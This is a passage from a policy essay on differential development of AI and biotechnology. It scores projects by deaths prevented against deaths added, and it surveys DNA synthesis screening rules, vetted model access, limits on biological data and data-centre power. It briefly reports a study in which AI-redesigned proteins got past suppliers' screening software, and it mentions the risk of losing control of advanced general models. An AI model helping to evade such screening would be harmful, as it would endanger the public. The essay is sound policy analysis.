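| Unrestricted release of an advanced general model | 100,000 | 20,000 | 5 |

The general model has the largest net benefit, preventing 80,000 more deaths a year than it adds, but the lowest score. The software and the vaccine model together prevent as many deaths as the general model, but they add only 1,600 while it adds 20,000. If the agreed limit were 2,000 added deaths, the funder would back the software and the vaccine model but not the general model.

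The funder should recalculate after each choice, because projects overlap. If the software and the vaccine model already prevent 60,000 of the deaths that the general model would have prevented, releasing the general model prevents only 40,000 more, and its score falls to 2. Safeguards that prevented 89% of the deaths it would add, as experts forecast for one influenza scenario, would raise the score to 18. But if the model also had a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing human extinction, that alone would add 80,000 expected deaths, and the funder should reject it.

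The score is infinite for a harmless project that saves just one life, so funders also need to compare lives saved per dollar. It can also be hard to predict what a discovery will lead to. In the 1960s, Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to develop the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks differential development works best for technologies with simple, direct effects and less well for general-purpose ones, which include the most capable AI models.

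### Can useful and harmful techniques be separated?

In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful technology can't be separated from harmful technology: "it is never possible to separate the lions from the lambs". He observed that military secrecy lasted perhaps five years, and he expected any division between useful and harmful subjects to disappear within ten. A few years' lead might be enough for an army, but protection from a dangerous technology would have to last. A ban would also need worldwide enforcement, and countries would have a strong incentive to cheat.

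Clancy replies that several years of differential development could be very valuable if transformative AI is close. He adds that funders can put more effort into safety without trying to slow science.

The history of bans suggests that von Neumann was too pessimistic about some technologies. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, and when a single authority can enforce the rules. Countries banned blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them in battle. But the United States failed to contain strong encryption in the 1990s because people could easily copy the code. Training an advanced AI model takes a huge data centre, which inspectors could find, but a model that anyone can download is as easy to copy as encryption software. A limit is therefore much more likely to work before a model is released than after.

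Specialised models also bring dangers. In August 2026, *Science* published a study in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The viruses infect bacteria and could lead to new treatments, but the study shows that AI can help design a complete virus. In an October 2025 study, researchers found that some AI-redesigned protein sequences could get past the software that DNA suppliers use to screen orders. They did not show that the proteins would be dangerous, and the screening companies issued fixes before the study came out.

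A narrow biology model is very unlikely to seize power, so using one instead of an advanced general model removes most of the risk of losing control. But it may do little to reduce the risk of misuse. AI can also help defend against misuse. The start-up Radical Numerics claims its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

The distinction between specialised and general models is also weakening, because general models now do more of the scientific work. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, where it tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures over six rounds, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. The cost of the ingredients for a standard protein fell 40%, from $698 to $422 a gram.

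This result is good evidence that general models can speed up research, but weaker evidence that the benefits require the most advanced ones. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and developers have released much more capable models since. The experiment also improved a known process, which is easier than finding a new treatment. If scientists can get similar results from older general models with good safeguards, they lose little by waiting for safer versions of the newest models.

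Some economists give a different reason for not slowing down. Clancy describes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which a larger economy faces more danger each year, but people spend more on safety as they get richer. Faster growth can then reduce the total danger by bringing that spending forward. This is a reasonable argument for growth in general, but governments that can already afford more safety research don't need to get richer before funding it.

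### Rules on synthetic DNA

Screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA is the most developed measure that could reduce misuse while keeping AI's benefits. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US* describes an earlier US framework that required suppliers of federally funded researchers to take six steps from 26 April 2025. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* reports that the Trump administration scrapped the framework that year and promised a more enforceable version. Some of the old timetable apparently survived, though. In *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, Ram (2026) wrote on 2 October 2026 that suppliers would soon have to judge sequences by what they do rather than what they resemble, but that the promised guidance had not appeared.

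The White House issued the replacement on 5 November, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new policy. Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the benchtop machines that make them from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA. They must also verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

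The DNA screening requirement binds only people who take federal money, so screening is still voluntary for private buyers and the suppliers who serve only them. Bipartisan bills in Congress could extend the requirement to the whole market. In June, the heads of leading AI companies called for mandatory screening, and major American DNA suppliers have also backed a law.

Foreign suppliers are another gap. About 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, according to ChinaTalk. The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* reports that Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024 and is considering a law. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign companies may adopt American standards anyway to sell to American customers.

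*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the grant-maker Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. Sentinel wants more than 80% of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90% of providers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80% screened and 90% of those recognised a dangerous order, 72% of all providers would catch it. The other 28% would be a serious weakness if attackers could identify them, so Sentinel also wants to keep attackers unsure which providers they are. It says advances in AI and DNA assembly have already made current screening less reliable.

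Legitimate researchers will spend some time and money complying with the new American rules. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomes the rules but expects a lot of extra work for biosafety officers, according to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*. The institute that must test the screening software has no guaranteed funding to do so, which could delay certification. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* lists the cost of screening tools as a barrier for suppliers and presents shared software that could reduce that cost.

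### Access, data and electricity

Vetted access means letting approved laboratories use AI capabilities that the public version blocks. Anthropic does this with Mythos 5.2, and CEPI plans to do it with its vaccine-design engine. These choices are voluntary. The Straits Times reports that in June 2026 President Trump asked AI companies to give the government access to their models but did not require it. He had revoked the previous administration's main AI order in 2025.

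Approval takes time. Vaccine researchers working on mpox waited several weeks for access to AlphaFold 3, and small, little-known laboratories may wait longer. Developers could reduce these delays by approving institutions before an outbreak, so that their scientists can start work on the first day.

Governments could also restrict the small share of biological data that would most help someone make a pathogen more dangerous. Current rules only partly do this. A policy of 20 July 2026 limits US federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can give pathogens new or more harmful abilities. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that stopping privately funded work would require a new law. Even some scientists who favour tighter rules fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

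Two bills introduced in September would protect genetic data systems from malicious actors, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. British ministers are considering whether to intervene in AI companies' partnerships with institutions that hold large genome datasets. Neither the July policy nor the bills limit the data that developers may use to train a model. Broad limits would make it harder to predict which new viruses are dangerous, because scientists need larger datasets to do so. Limiting only the riskiest data would do less damage to vaccine research.

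Rules on how data centres get and use power would reduce climate harm without restricting any research. Ireland's energy regulator decided in December 2025 that new data centres must match most of their yearly use with additional renewable power. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, makes large new electricity users cut demand in grid emergencies, though its purpose is to protect the grid rather than the climate. Elsewhere, technology companies mostly sign clean-power contracts voluntarily.

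Such a condition works only if it leads to new clean supply. If it halved the 350 Mt that data centres are likely to emit in 2035, each year of that reduction would prevent about 39,000 deaths (arithmetic). Researchers would pay somewhat more for computing, though a carbon price would spread the cost across the whole economy.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

Poorer countries have the most to gain from AI's help with the climate. On Bressler's estimates, if businesses achieved all the savings the IEA thinks possible, each year's net cut in emissions would prevent about 237,000 deaths, 197,000 of them in low and lower-middle-income countries.

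But if businesses achieved only 30% of the savings, rebound cancelled 30% of that, and faster growth added 315 Mt of emissions, AI would cause about 84,000 deaths for each year of emissions, including about 69,000 in the same countries. Both cases are arithmetic and leave out the protection that higher incomes provide. Many of the people harmed would get little of the extra income.

Extinction, by contrast, would affect everyone equally. A country whose people receive only a fifth of the average benefit per person has a break-even extinction risk of about 0.02%, compared with 0.12% for the world. Its government could therefore reasonably oppose a system that richer countries want to build, even if they all agreed on the probabilities. At present, the decision rests mainly with a few companies and their host governments.

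Safeguards can also be unfair to laboratories in poor countries, which may struggle to pay for the constant updates that screening software needs. The Hindustan Times article suggests that India could provide affordable biosecurity services across the Global South, as it has done with digital identity and payments.

Funders can include these differences in the ranking by counting only the protection that people will receive. In the invented example, the vaccine-design model prevents 60,000 deaths a year. If 58% of those deaths were in lower-middle-income countries, as in the model of a 100-day COVID-19 vaccine, and doses reached those countries too late to prevent half of them, the total would fall to about 43,000. The score would fall from 40 to 28. Paying for those doses and the factories to make them would prevent the other 17,000 deaths without adding any risk from AI.
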